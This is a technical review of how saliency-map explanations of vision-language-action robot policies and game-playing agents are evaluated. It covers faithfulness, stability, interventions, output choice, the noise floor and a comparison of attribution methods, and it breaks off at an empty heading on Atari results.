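# Evaluating saliency explanations of robot policies: faithfulness, stability and causal claims

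## Robot policies, saliency maps and the two standards for judging them

An embodied policy is a learned function that maps a robot's or simulated agent's observations, often along with a language instruction, to actions. A saliency map gives each part of that input, such as an image patch or a word, a score meant to show how much it matters for an output. The many methods for computing saliency maps often produce different maps for the same policy at the same moment. To choose between methods, researchers mostly apply two standards, faithfulness and stability. Faithfulness is how accurately the map reflects what drives the policy's output. Stability is how little the map changes when the input changes slightly.

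### What goes in, what comes out, and how people read the map

Most current work concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), embodied policies built on a model already trained on images and text. One of the most studied is π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran it on a simulated arm with three colour cameras, placed in front, overhead and on the wrist. The arm takes 20 control steps a second. Every eight steps, the model receives the three current images and the instruction, and outputs a chunk of 16 future actions. Each action is eight continuous numbers, seven for the joint angles and one for the gripper, so a chunk contains 128 numbers. The robot carries out the first eight actions and discards the rest, and then the model runs again on fresh images. A rollout is a full run of the policy in its environment, in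 which each action changes the policy's next observations.

Navigation agents have a simpler output. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that follow written directions through photographed buildings. At each step the agent has the instruction (about 30 words on average in one of the two datasets), a panorama divided into 36 views, and an internal state carried over from earlier steps. It uses these to pick its next location from a short list of reachable ones.

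For π0.5, each camera image enters the model as a grid of 16 by 16 patches, so a map over all three views has 768 scores. People usually view these scores as a heatmap over the image, and the scores for an instruction as a row of coloured words. The reader finds the hot patches, notes which object lies under them, and concludes that the policy is "looking at" that object. That conclusion needs care because the scores may come from weights inside the network, from gradients, or from covering parts of the image and recording how the action changes, and none of these methods identifies objects.

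### Faithful, stable, plausible

A saliency map can also be judged by its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers kept confusing plausibility with faithfulness. They also argued that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. Nor do better decisions by users show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap over text that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking maps and do better at their task, even though the maps were unrelated to how the model reached its answers.

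The gap also appears in a real navigation agent, which did not use quite the same words as people did. Chen and colleagues had records of the words that human annotators relied on at each step of a route. In buildings the agent had seen in training, erasing those words changed 34.8% of its decisions, while erasing the same number of words chosen by a gradient-based saliency method changed 45.4%.

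Stability has a separate origin. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argued that similar inputs should get similar explanations, and showed that the methods of the time failed badly at this. In one example, an image classifier gave a photograph of a bull mastiff a probability of 0.7308 and an almost indistinguishable copy 0.7307, yet the two saliency maps looked quite different. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that inferring unfaithfulness from such a difference requires assuming that the model reaches similar outputs on similar inputs by similar reasoning. That assumption is often reasonable, but it isn't guaranteed to hold.

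An invented case shows how far the three properties can come apart. A robot learns to pick up a cup in a kitchen where, in every demonstration, the cup stands directly below a poster. The resulting policy finds the poster's lower edge, using whichever stretch of it happens to be sharpest in the frame, and sends the gripper to a fixed spot underneath. The cup's own pixels have no effect on the arm. In that kitchen the robot succeeds every time. Here are four maps of this one policy:

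| Where the high scores fall | Plausible | Stable | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the cup, until a slight change of light moves them to the tap | Yes, in the frame shown | No | No |
| On the same patch of bare counter, whatever the image | No | Yes | No |
| On the stretch of poster edge in use, which jumps between near-identical frames | No | No | Yes |
| On the cup, in every frame | Yes | Yes | No |

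The last map is the most worrying because it passes two of the three tests. A reviewer who saw it would probably approve the robot for a second kitchen, where the gripper would close without grasping anything.

Researchers call what this policy has done shortcut learning. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes it as exploiting a correlation that is easier to learn than the intended rule but fails once conditions change. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) gives an example similar to the poster, in which a background texture always accompanies the object in the training data. If *u* is the object's shape and position, *v* is the texture and *a* is the action, a good policy satisfies P(a | u, v) = P(a | u). This means that, for a given object shape and position, the texture should make no difference to the action.

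### Interventions and counterfactuals

Recordings from the first kitchen cannot reveal the problem, because the cup and the poster always appear together. Someone has to take the poster down and run the robot again. This is an intervention, a deliberate change to an input or internal state to see how it affects the output. It is usually written do(X = x), which means setting X to the value x rather than waiting until X happens to take that value. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) places intervention on the middle rung of computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, above association, which is what tends to occur with what. Each step up requires stronger assumptions or more data.

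Counterfactuals, on the top rung, concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, given what did happen. An example is whether a robot that grasped a cup this morning would have missed it if the poster had hung a metre to the right. For one pass through a network, this is nearly answerable, because an engineer can feed in the same images with the poster moved and keep the weights and random noise fixed. It is much harder for a whole run in a real kitchen, because nobody can restore the kitchen exactly, so the answer depends on assumptions about how the world would have behaved. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts claims about neural networks by the same three rungs, and finds that researchers often describe evidence from the bottom rung in the language of the upper two. A heatmap of a network's internal weights,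 computed without changing anything, is easy to misreport in this way.

Interventions also allow a more precise definition of faithfulness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only relative to a stated family of interventions and a stated tolerance. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance, and the model's training must have included inputs altered in that way. The definition was written for language models, but the training condition matters at least as much for robots. If a grey rectangle is used to hide a cup, a policy that wasn't trained on images with such rectangles may react more to the rectangle than to the loss of the cup.

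### Three claims a map may support

The weakest claim is that the policy is *sensitive* to a region, meaning that changing what is there changes the output. Sensitivity alone shows little about how the region matters. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with words in place of image regions. On LIBERO-Object, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm picks up groceries, replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success rate from 98.2% to 64.9%, so the policy was sensitive to its instruction. But when the instruction named a different object in the same scene, the policy went for the original object in 86.5% of trials and the requested one in only 13.0%.

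A stronger claim is that the policy *needs* the region, meaning that the task fails without it. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLA-Trace* by masking target objects, the gripper, the robot's body or the background during full rollouts. Replacing the target objects with background lowered π0.5's average success rate by about 76 percentage points. Less reassuringly, masking the background also lowered average success for every model tested. A policy can be sensitive to a region without needing it. For example, a robot arm may waver when the front view of a cup blurs and still grasp the cup using the wrist camera. Whether a policy needs a region also always depends on how the region is removed. Shi and colleagues attach this condition to their experiments on cutting connections inside the network.

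People usually want to draw a still stronger conclusion, that the policy acts *because of the object* shown in the region. Masking pixels can't establish this by itself, since one patch of pixels can carry several kinds of information (the presence of a cup, the height of the counter, the fact that this is the familiar kitchen). The classic warning comes from agents playing the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a gap, or tunnel, through the wall of bricks lets the ball reach the top layers. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) had a map with high scores on such a tunnel, which seemed to confirm the popular idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels. When they mirrored the brick pattern to put the tunnel on the other side, the high scores did not carry over to it. They also surveyed other researchers' use of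 these maps and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with any further experiment.

The robot version of that test is to move the object and watch the arm. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with π0.5 in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. They also measured attention, the internal weights that set how much one part of the input draws on another. After the move, attention from the object's name to its new position was 6.4 times the image average. In their reaching tests, the arm went to the new position in 42 of 200 episodes and mostly went back to where the object had stood in training, although anyone shown a heatmap of that attention would expect it to go to the new position.

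The heatmap was still partly faithful. Blocking the route by which the instruction reaches the action through the image reduced successful reaches from 29 (on a stricter count) to 0, so the policy was using what it had located. Blocking the direct route from the instruction to the action raised reaches from 29 to 64. The direct route had been overriding the weaker influence through the image, but a map of image patches cannot show this because the direct route runs through the words. This is a good reason to follow Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

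### Who needs the comparison

Users differ in the claims they need and in how they weigh the two standards. An engineer debugging a policy wants to find the poster and vary it in the next round of training data. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that an explanation used for debugging should include even erratic influences, while a map limited to steady ones is more useful to someone who wants to understand the task itself.

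Others want to predict failure in new scenes before the robot enters them. The 2026 *Embodied Interpretability* study made maps with its Interventional Significance Score (ISS), which blurs random image regions and scores each region by how much the action changes. It then measured how much of the high-scoring area fell in nuisance regions, parts of the image that should not affect the correct action, such as a wall or a distractor object. Across 41 tasks and five random seeds, that share correlated at −0.77 with the success rate. This is promising, but the tasks included both familiar and unfamiliar ones, and an unfamiliar scene could scatter the map and lower the success rate without either causing the other.

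In a safety review, someone has to decide whether to trust the robot. Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues note in *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction* that a good explanation should sometimes lower trust, as when a robot does the right thing for the wrong reason. A plausible but unfaithful map raises trust when it should lower it. One ISS map takes about five seconds to produce, while the policy makes a decision in 0.08 seconds, so ISS is too slow for live control, but reviewers can still use it on recordings.

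### Why robots are harder than image classifiers

Many of the methods for testing saliency maps come from image classification, where the model labels each image independently. But a robot policy's actions change its later inputs. If masking the cup shifts the gripper by a centimetre, all the later images change too. By the end of the rollout, the effect of the mask is mixed with the effects of the robot having moved differently.

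Erasing an input at one step can understate its importance if the agent remembers it from an earlier step. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent told to go to the living room and then turn left. Erasing the word "living" at the second step may not change what the agent does, because its internal state already holds the word from the first. The word would then look unimportant even though the agent still remembers it. To avoid this, they erase the word from the start and force the agent along its original path, so that it reaches the step in question with the same views but without the word.

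Several cameras show the same object, so covering it in one view may change little even if the policy depends on it heavily. The maps for the separate views can also differ. In one jar-closing example from Zhang and colleagues, with noise added to the images, the share of high-scoring area in nuisance regions for a single decision was 0.09 for the wrist camera, 0.29 for the front camera and 0.35 for the overhead camera.

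Finally, robot actions are continuous. A saliency map for a classifier can explain the score for one class, such as "bull mastiff", but a VLA outputs a block of joint angles, so someone must first decide how to measure a change in it. ISS uses the squared difference between the original and altered actions, which is a fair measure as long as the policy has one preferred movement. If the policy could pass an obstacle on either side, blurring a patch might switch it from left to right, and the squared difference would then depend more on the width of the obstacle than on the importance of the patch.

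## Choosing which action, value or time step to explain

A saliency map explains one number that the policy produces, and a pixel that matters a lot to one number may not matter at all to another. An evaluator therefore has to choose the number before comparing methods and use it for every map and test. Otherwise a method can score worse simply because its map explains a different number.

### Discrete actions

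The logit of the chosen action can be a bad guide to an agent's choice. A navigation or game-playing agent gives each available action a raw score, called a logit. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose an agent has three moves with logits of 2, 1 and 0, so it gives the first a probability of 0.67. One mask lowers all three logits by 1, but the probabilities stay the same and so does the agent's behaviour. Another mask raises only the second logit, from 1 to 3. The first move's logit is still 2, but its probability falls to 0.26 and the agent now prefers the second move.

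*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of the first kind of error in chess, in which the engine Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it changes the expected reward of every move by roughly the same amount, so earlier methods marked the queen as salient. Puri and colleagues put the expected rewards through a softmax, which cancels any shift that all the moves share.

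SARFA's treatment of a black pawn in the same position is more debatable. Removing the pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive without changing the expected reward of the move Stockfish played, and SARFA is designed to give such pieces a low score. But if the question is why Stockfish played one bishop move rather than the other, the pawn is surely part of the answer, and the gap between the two moves' logits is a better number to explain.

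Explaining the logit gap is also useful when the agent is very confident. If an agent has two actions and a mask cuts the gap between their logits from 10 to 5, the probability of the chosen action falls only from 0.99995 to 0.993, so a saliency map based on that probability would show almost no effect.

Log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability, measures proportional changes, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.09 counts the same as a fall from 0.01 to 0.001. It suits policies that output an action as a series of tokens, because the log-likelihood of the whole action is the sum over its tokens. But the evaluator must hold the earlier tokens fixed, or a change in the first token will alter all the later ones. *VISTA* (2026) does this for a VLA with discrete actions. It generates the tokens from the original image, then feeds the same earlier tokens to the model with a distorted image. It compares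 the two distributions for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, their average log-ratio, which covers every possible token and not just the chosen one.

### How good the state is, and why the agent chose this action

Many game-playing agents output Q-values instead of probabilities. The Q-value of an action is the expected total reward if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) splits the Q-value into two parts, Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a). V is the value of the current state, and A is the advantage of the action, which is how much better or worse it is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state.

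In this invented Pac-Man example, the agent has four moves and chooses the first. The advantage in the table is each move's Q-value minus the average Q-value of the four moves.

| Frame | Q-values of the four moves | Q-value of the first move | Advantage of the first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 50, 49, 48, 49 | 50 | +1 |
| Game score hidden | 10, 9, 8, 9 | 10 | +1 |
| Ghost hidden | 49, 52, 48, 51 | 49 | −1 |

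Hiding the score lowers the Q-value by 40 but doesn't change the agent's move. Hiding the ghost lowers it by only 1, but the agent then goes a different way. A saliency map of the Q-value would be 40 times higher on the score than on the ghost. That map would correctly explain the agent's estimate of how well the game will go, but it would be quite wrong as an explanation of why the agent made this move.

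Real agents show the same difference. Wang and colleagues trained a network with separate streams for value and advantage on the driving game Enduro, then used gradients to make a saliency map for each stream. The value map highlighted the score and the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear. The advantage map highlighted little until a car was immediately in front. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) examined maps from five methods. None of the SARFA maps they examined marked the score, while maps from the other methods regularly did. In their benchmark, the best method also depended on whether they measured the Q-value or the advantage.

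If the baseline V is the Q-value of the best action, an agent that always takes the best action has an advantage of zero by definition, and masking doesn't change the advantage until another action becomes the best. The journal version of the benchmark, by Huber, Limmer and André (2022), subtracts the average Q-value instead, as in the table. This avoids the problem but creates another. If a mask makes one already hopeless move 40 points worse, the average over four moves falls by 10 and the chosen move's advantage rises by 10, although nothing about the choice has changed. The gap to the second-best action doesn't have this flaw.

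Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give two small examples in which explaining the predicted return doesn't show which inputs determine the action. They use Shapley values, which credit each input with its average contribution as the inputs become known in every possible order. In the first example, a small grid where the best move is always north, the expected return is 8 from the two lower squares and 9 from the two upper ones. With the position unknown, the predicted return is 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces it to 8, so the vertical coordinate gets −0.5, although it has no effect on what the agent does. The second example is noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent. The agent always draws, so every position has a value of zero and every square gets zero credit, including the two enemy marks that force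 the agent to block.

An explanation can also target the return the agent actually achieves, which is distinct from the action it chooses and the return it predicts. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) describes a car that turns right because of a road sign when the left-hand route is equally short. The sign explains the turn but does not affect the length of the journey. An engineer who masks the sign and measures only the car's success would conclude that the sign is irrelevant.

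### Continuous actions and their units

For a robot arm, evaluators usually measure how much the policy's action changes when the image is masked. If a is the action for the original image and a′ is the action for the masked one, the squared distance between them is D = Σⱼ (aⱼ − a′ⱼ)², with one term for each joint and one for the gripper.

This sum mixes units. For example, an arm might have seven joint angles in radians and a gripper command between 0 and 1. If hiding the cup changes every joint angle by 0.05 radians (about three degrees), then D = 7 × 0.05² = 0.0175. If hiding a shadow leaves the joints alone but changes the gripper command from 1.0 to 0.75, then D = 0.25² = 0.0625. The shadow scores more than three times as high as the cup, but if the controller treats every command above 0.7 as "open", hiding the shadow doesn't change what the gripper does.

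A single joint can dominate D in the same way. Rolling the wrist by 0.3 radians adds 0.09 to D and may rotate the gripper without changing its position. Turning the shoulder by 0.05 radians adds only 0.0025, but it moves the gripper 4 centimetres when the arm is extended to 80 centimetres.

The usual remedy is to divide each difference by a scale sⱼ before squaring it, often the standard deviation of that output in the training demonstrations. With scales of 0.1 radians for the joints and 0.5 for the gripper, the cup scores 1.75 and the shadow 0.25, which is the sensible order. But if the joints' standard deviation in training were 0.3 radians, the cup would score 0.19 and the shadow would again score higher. Scaling removes the units but doesn't determine which movements matter, so evaluators should publish their scales and report the gripper separately.

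Another option is to keep only the outputs that the task depends on. Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, weighted a robot's seven outputs and set the weights for rotation and the gripper to zero. They did this because their arm started directly above the object, and they had found that rotation and the gripper then made little difference to success. This left a score in metres, which is easy to interpret. They counted a distractor object as influencing the policy if blurring it changed the predicted movement by an average of at least 2 millimetres per step. The same score would be unsuitable for a task such as unscrewing a lid, which depends on rotation.

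### When squared distance stands in for KL divergence

Squared distance also has a statistical justification. Suppose the policy draws its action from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ for the original image and μ′ for the masked one, and with the same variance σ² in every dimension both times. The KL divergence is the average of log P(a) − log P′(a) over actions drawn from the original distribution P. Because the variances are equal, the normalising constants cancel, which leaves the average of (‖a − μ′‖² − ‖a − μ‖²) / 2σ². In d dimensions, the average of ‖a − μ‖² is dσ², and the average of ‖a − μ′‖² is dσ² + ‖μ − μ′‖². Subtracting one from the other gives:

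KL = ‖μ − μ′‖² / 2σ²

If each output has its own variance, the result is half the sum of (μⱼ − μ′ⱼ)² / σⱼ². This is the scaled distance again, but scaled by the policy's randomness for a given image instead of the spread of the training data.

The squared distance between mean actions and the KL divergence are no longer equivalent if the mask changes the variance. For example, a mask that doubles σ in one dimension without moving the mean gives a squared distance of zero but a KL divergence of 0.32. The equivalence also does not hold when the policy has two good options, a limitation that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge for ISS.

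In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a robot arm to push a T-shaped block that it could approach from the left or the right. The policy learned both routes and committed to one in each rollout.

In the earlier example of a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side, half of the policy's samples might go 10 centimetres to the left and half 10 centimetres to the right. The average path then runs straight into the obstacle, although the policy never takes it. If a mask makes every sample go straight ahead, the robot crashes every time, but the average path doesn't change, so the squared distance between the averages is zero. A mask that sends every sample to the left is harmless, but it scores 100 square centimetres because it moves the average by 10 centimetres.

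When a policy can take more than one route, it is better to draw many samples for each image, sort them by route, and compare the share taking each route between images. Distances between actions are then meaningful within a route. This takes a lot of computation. With 50 samples per image and an even split between two routes, the standard error of each share is about 7 percentage points, so detecting a small shift would require many more samples.

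### Which actions in the chunk, and which moment

When a policy predicts a chunk of actions, the evaluator has to choose which ones to count. π0.5 predicts 16 actions and executes the first eight. If hiding a patch moves one joint by 0.1 radians in each of the last eight actions and changes nothing in the first eight, the average squared distance is 0.005 over the whole chunk but zero over the executed actions. An evaluator who wants to explain what the robot did should count only the executed actions. The discarded ones are still useful for explaining the motion the policy predicted next, but they belong in a separate score.

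A saliency map also explains very little at a moment when hardly anything depends on the agent's next action, such as on an empty road in Enduro. People tend to pick frames where the map looks interesting, which can be avoided by fixing a selection rule in advance. *PRISM* (2026), a study of precision in robot policies, took its observations at fixed fractions of each stage of a task and used the opening and closing of the gripper to separate the stages.

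A few well-chosen frames may be enough to compare saliency settings. Huber and colleagues ranked 28 settings of one saliency method on 1,000 frames of Pac-Man, then tried to reproduce the ranking with only ten frames. An algorithm that selects varied frames produced their best set, whose ranking for action choice had a correlation of 0.96 with the full ranking. That correlation is probably optimistic, since it was the best of 22 sets on a single game. When they relaxed the variety requirement, the algorithm did worse than random selection.

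### The noise floor

According to *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (2026), most VLAs generate their chunks by diffusion or flow matching. Both methods start from random noise and refine it into a chunk in small steps, so the same image and instruction produce a different chunk each time. Some of the change after masking is therefore due to this randomness.

To measure how much a policy's output varies by chance, an evaluator can run the policy on one unchanged input 20 times with fresh noise and compute the squared distance between each of the 190 pairs of outputs. The average is the noise floor, and the 95th percentile shows how large a difference chance can easily produce. If each of eight outputs varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, the floor is 2 × 8 × 0.02² = 0.0064. A mask that turns one joint by 0.05 radians adds only 0.0025.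 With fresh noise before and after masking, the expected distance is 0.0089, most of which comes from the noise. Hancock and colleagues drew several action chunks from the original image and several from the altered one, then subtracted them in pairs. Unless both members of a pair share the same noise, this gives a positive score even to a region with no effect.

Using the same noise draw before and after masking solves most of the problem. A patch that the policy ignores then scores zero, apart from rounding errors. In the example, if the mask shifts every sample equally, the distance is exactly 0.0025. There is also direct evidence that shared noise cancels in real VLAs. *Does Initial Noise Induce Directional Bias in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) found that a given draw pushed the actions of π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 in similar directions under different conditions, and that reversing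 its sign tended to reverse the push. A diffusion policy like that of Chi and colleagues adds fresh noise at every step, so the evaluator has to fix all of those draws, not just the first.

Evaluators should average over several shared draws, because a mask may have a large effect with one draw and almost none with another, especially when the policy has two routes. They should also count how often the route changes and report the noise floor next to the paired result. In the example, the patch does affect the computation, but its effect is less than half the difference between two ordinary runs on the same image.

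## The methods to compare and the test of whether they depend on the policy

After choosing the number to explain, an evaluator makes saliency maps of it with different methods and compares them. Some methods use values the policy already computes, others need gradients, and those that take the most computation run the policy many times on altered images. In this table, f is the number to explain, x is the input and i is one part of it, such as a pixel, a patch or a word. A forward pass is one run of the policy, and a backward pass computes gradients.

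| Method | Score for part i | Cost of one map |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | ∂f/∂xᵢ | One forward and one backward pass |
| Gradient times input | xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt | One forward and one backward pass per step, often about 50 steps |
| Grad-CAM | max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖᵢ), where wₖ is the average of ∂f/∂Aₖⱼ over all positions j | One forward and one backward pass |
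| Attention weights | Σⱼ αⱼᵢ | No extra pass |
| Attention times gradient | Σ max(0, αⱼᵢ · ∂f/∂αⱼᵢ), over words j, heads and layers | One forward and one backward pass |
| Token norm | ‖zᵢ‖ | No extra pass |
| Occlusion | f(x) − f(x with i hidden) | One forward pass per region |
| SARFA | 2KΔp / (K + Δp) | One forward pass per region |
| RISE | Σₙ mₙᵢ f(x ⊙ mₙ) / (pN) | N forward passes |
| ISS | Σₙ (1 − mₙᵢ) ‖aₙ − a‖² / ((1 − p)N) | N + 1 forward passes |

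### Gradients

The plain gradient measures how fast f changes as one input value moves slightly, so it can miss an input that has already had its full effect. For example, a delivery robot's brake command might be min(x, 1), where x grows as an obstacle gets nearer. At x = 2 the brake is fully on because of the obstacle, but moving the obstacle slightly changes nothing, so the gradient is zero, and multiplying it by the input still gives zero. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline b to the real input, then multiplies the average by x − b. The baseline stands for missing information and is 0 here. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole brake command.

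The weakness of Integrated Gradients is that its scores depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel scores zero even if the policy relies on it, so the method would miss a black gripper. Gradient times input likewise gives a score of zero to any input value of zero, which is mid-grey if the model rescales pixels to run from −1 to 1.

All these methods need access to the network's internals. For a flow-matching policy such as π0.5, the backward pass also has to run through every refinement step, which takes a lot of memory.

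Grad-CAM uses the feature maps Aₖ of a late convolutional layer, each of which records where in the image one learned pattern occurs. It weights each feature map by its average gradient and adds the weighted maps to produce a saliency map. The averaging can hide a pattern that pushes the arm left in one part of the image and right in another, because the two gradients cancel. The saliency map is also coarse, since late layers have few spatial positions. A vision transformer has no late convolutional layer, so the evaluator has to choose a substitute.

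### Attention and token norms

In a transformer, the attention weight αⱼᵢ sets how much token j draws on token i. For their attention baseline, Zhang and colleagues averaged these weights over the attention heads in the last block of π0.5's vision encoder, then summed them over j. A patch therefore scores high if the other patches draw on it heavily. Their token-norm baseline scores each patch by the length of the vector zᵢ that the encoder outputs for it.

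Neither score involves the action. An attention weight also leaves out the length of the content vector it multiplies. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a content vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 1 contributes 0.2. Chen and colleagues therefore included a method that scores each word by the length of its weighted vector, ‖αᵢv(xᵢ)‖.

Multiplying attention by its gradient makes the scores depend on the action being explained. In *Explaining Navigation Decisions*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2026) take f to be the logit of the navigation agent's chosen action. They multiply the attention from each instruction word to each image patch by the gradient of f with respect to that attention. They keep the positive products and add them up over eight middle layers, giving more weight to heads with larger gradients. This gives a score for every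 pair of word and patch, including patches in past images.

The formula omits negative influences. It also covers only attention from words to patches, so it may miss information that travels from the image to the action without passing through a word. Yao and colleagues then apply a filter that weakens isolated patches unless they are strongly linked to a particular word. If a policy relies on a small poster that the instruction never mentions, the filter could remove the most important part of the map. It is safer to evaluate the raw and filtered maps as separate methods.

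### Hiding one region at a time

Occlusion covers one region, runs the policy again and records the fall in f. It doesn't require access to the network's internals, but its computing time rises quickly with resolution. On 84-by-84-pixel Atari images, Huber and colleagues needed about 10.9 seconds per map when hiding single pixels and 2.8 seconds when hiding two-by-two squares. The resulting map also depends on the colour of the covering square.

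SARFA, Puri and colleagues' method, hides regions in the same way but combines two measurements, Δp and K. Δp is the drop in the softmax probability of the chosen action. K measures how little the mask disturbs the choice among the other actions. To get K, the evaluator leaves out the chosen action and applies a softmax to the rest, before and after masking. If D is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one, then K = 1/(1 + D). The score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is low if either is low.

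In the earlier example, an agent has three moves with logits of 2, 1 and 0. One mask lowers the first logit to 0, which cuts that move's probability from 0.67 to 0.21 and doesn't change the relative probabilities of the other two. K is then 1 and the score is 0.62. Another mask raises the second logit to 3, which cuts the first move's probability to 0.26. K falls to 0.85 and the score is 0.55. The penalty is surprisingly mild, given that Puri and colleagues wanted SARFA to discount changes like the second.

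Puri and colleagues also found that the harmonic mean matched the pieces that expert players had marked in 100 chess puzzles better than other ways of combining the two measurements, which is evidence of plausibility but not of faithfulness. Anyone implementing the method should take the formula from Puri and colleagues, because the appendix to the Atari benchmark gives K as the KL divergence itself, which would reverse K's effect.

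### Hiding many regions at once

RISE draws N random masks on a coarse grid, keeps each cell with probability p, and enlarges each mask to the size of the image. A pixel scores high if f tends to be high when the mask leaves that pixel visible. This suits a probability or a Q-value, but a robot arm's joint angles aren't better for being higher. ISS therefore scores the regions that a mask hides, by how far the action moves. Zhang and colleagues ran it on π0.5 as follows:

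1. Run the policy on the original images and store its action, a.
2. Make a blurred copy of each image.
3. Draw a mask on a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell stays sharp with probability p = 0.3 and otherwise takes its pixels from the blurred copy. Enlarge the mask to the size of the image.
4. Run the policy on the mixed images to get a new action, aₙ, and compute the squared distance ‖aₙ − a‖².
5. Add this distance to the total of every blurred cell.
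6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for N = 100 masks, then divide each total by N(1 − p) = 70, the expected number of masks that blur a given cell.
7. To cover a whole recording, make a map at regular intervals and interpolate between them.

A typical mask blurs 34 of the 49 cells. The paper's tables label p the "mask ratio", so a reader could easily blur 30% of the image instead of 70%.

The 100 masks took 5.18 seconds, about 66 times as long as the 0.079 seconds for a single run of the policy. The ratio is below 100 because the GPU processed the masked images in batches. The time grows in proportion to N and hardly depends on p. At the same rate, hiding each of π0.5's 768 patches in turn would take about 40 seconds.

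The expected score of a cell is the average change in the action when a mask blurs that cell along with about 70% of everything else. A cell that the policy ignores therefore still gets a positive score. Suppose that blurring the cup changes the action by a squared distance of 1 and blurring anything else has no effect. The cup scores 1, but a patch of wall scores 0.7, since 70% of the masks that blur the wall also blur the cup. Zhang and colleagues point out that subtracting a constant would not change the ranking of the cells, but it would affect any later measure that uses the size of the scores, so it is better to subtract the average change over all masks. The cup then scores 0.3 and the wall 0.

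Blurring many cells at once helps when two cameras show the same cup and the policy needs only one of them. Occlusion hides one view at a time, which changes nothing, so it gives both views a score of zero. If the masks for the two cameras are independent, ISS gives each view of the cup a score of 0.7 and the wall 0.49.

The fixed divisor of 70 is harder to justify. Zhang and colleagues preferred it to the number of masks that blurred a cell because, they argue, that number introduces bias and could be zero. But averaging over the masks that blurred the cell gives the same expected value, and the chance that all 100 masks miss a cell is 0.3¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. The fixed divisor also adds noise. If every mask changed the action by 1, a cell blurred by 65 masks would score 0.93 and a cell blurred by 75 would score 1.07, although the policy treats them identically.

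ISS does not alter the instruction, even though the formal definition of the score covers words too. Yao and colleagues note that it takes a lot of computation for navigation agents that use many past images. It also measures only the immediate change in the action, which may not determine whether the task succeeds. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) ranked inputs by their effect on success over full rollouts, and these rankings were better at identifying what the task needed than rankings based on the immediate change.

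### Scrambling the policy

None of these formulas guarantees that a map depends on what the policy has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test for this called parameter randomisation. The evaluator makes a map, replaces some of the network's trained weights with random ones, and makes the map again for the same input. If the map stays the same, the method cannot be explaining what the network learned, because randomising the weights destroys it.

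In the cascading version, the evaluator scrambles the output layer, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the input. In the independent version, the evaluator scrambles one layer at a time and leaves the rest intact, to see which layers the map depends on. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

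In their tests on image classifiers of the time, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in an image without using any network.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues scrambled several blocks of the network, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the correlation of the signed scores with the originals fell to about zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers. Whether such a method passes can therefore depend on whether the evaluator takes absolute values, as many people do when they draw a heatmap.

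### Results on Atari agents

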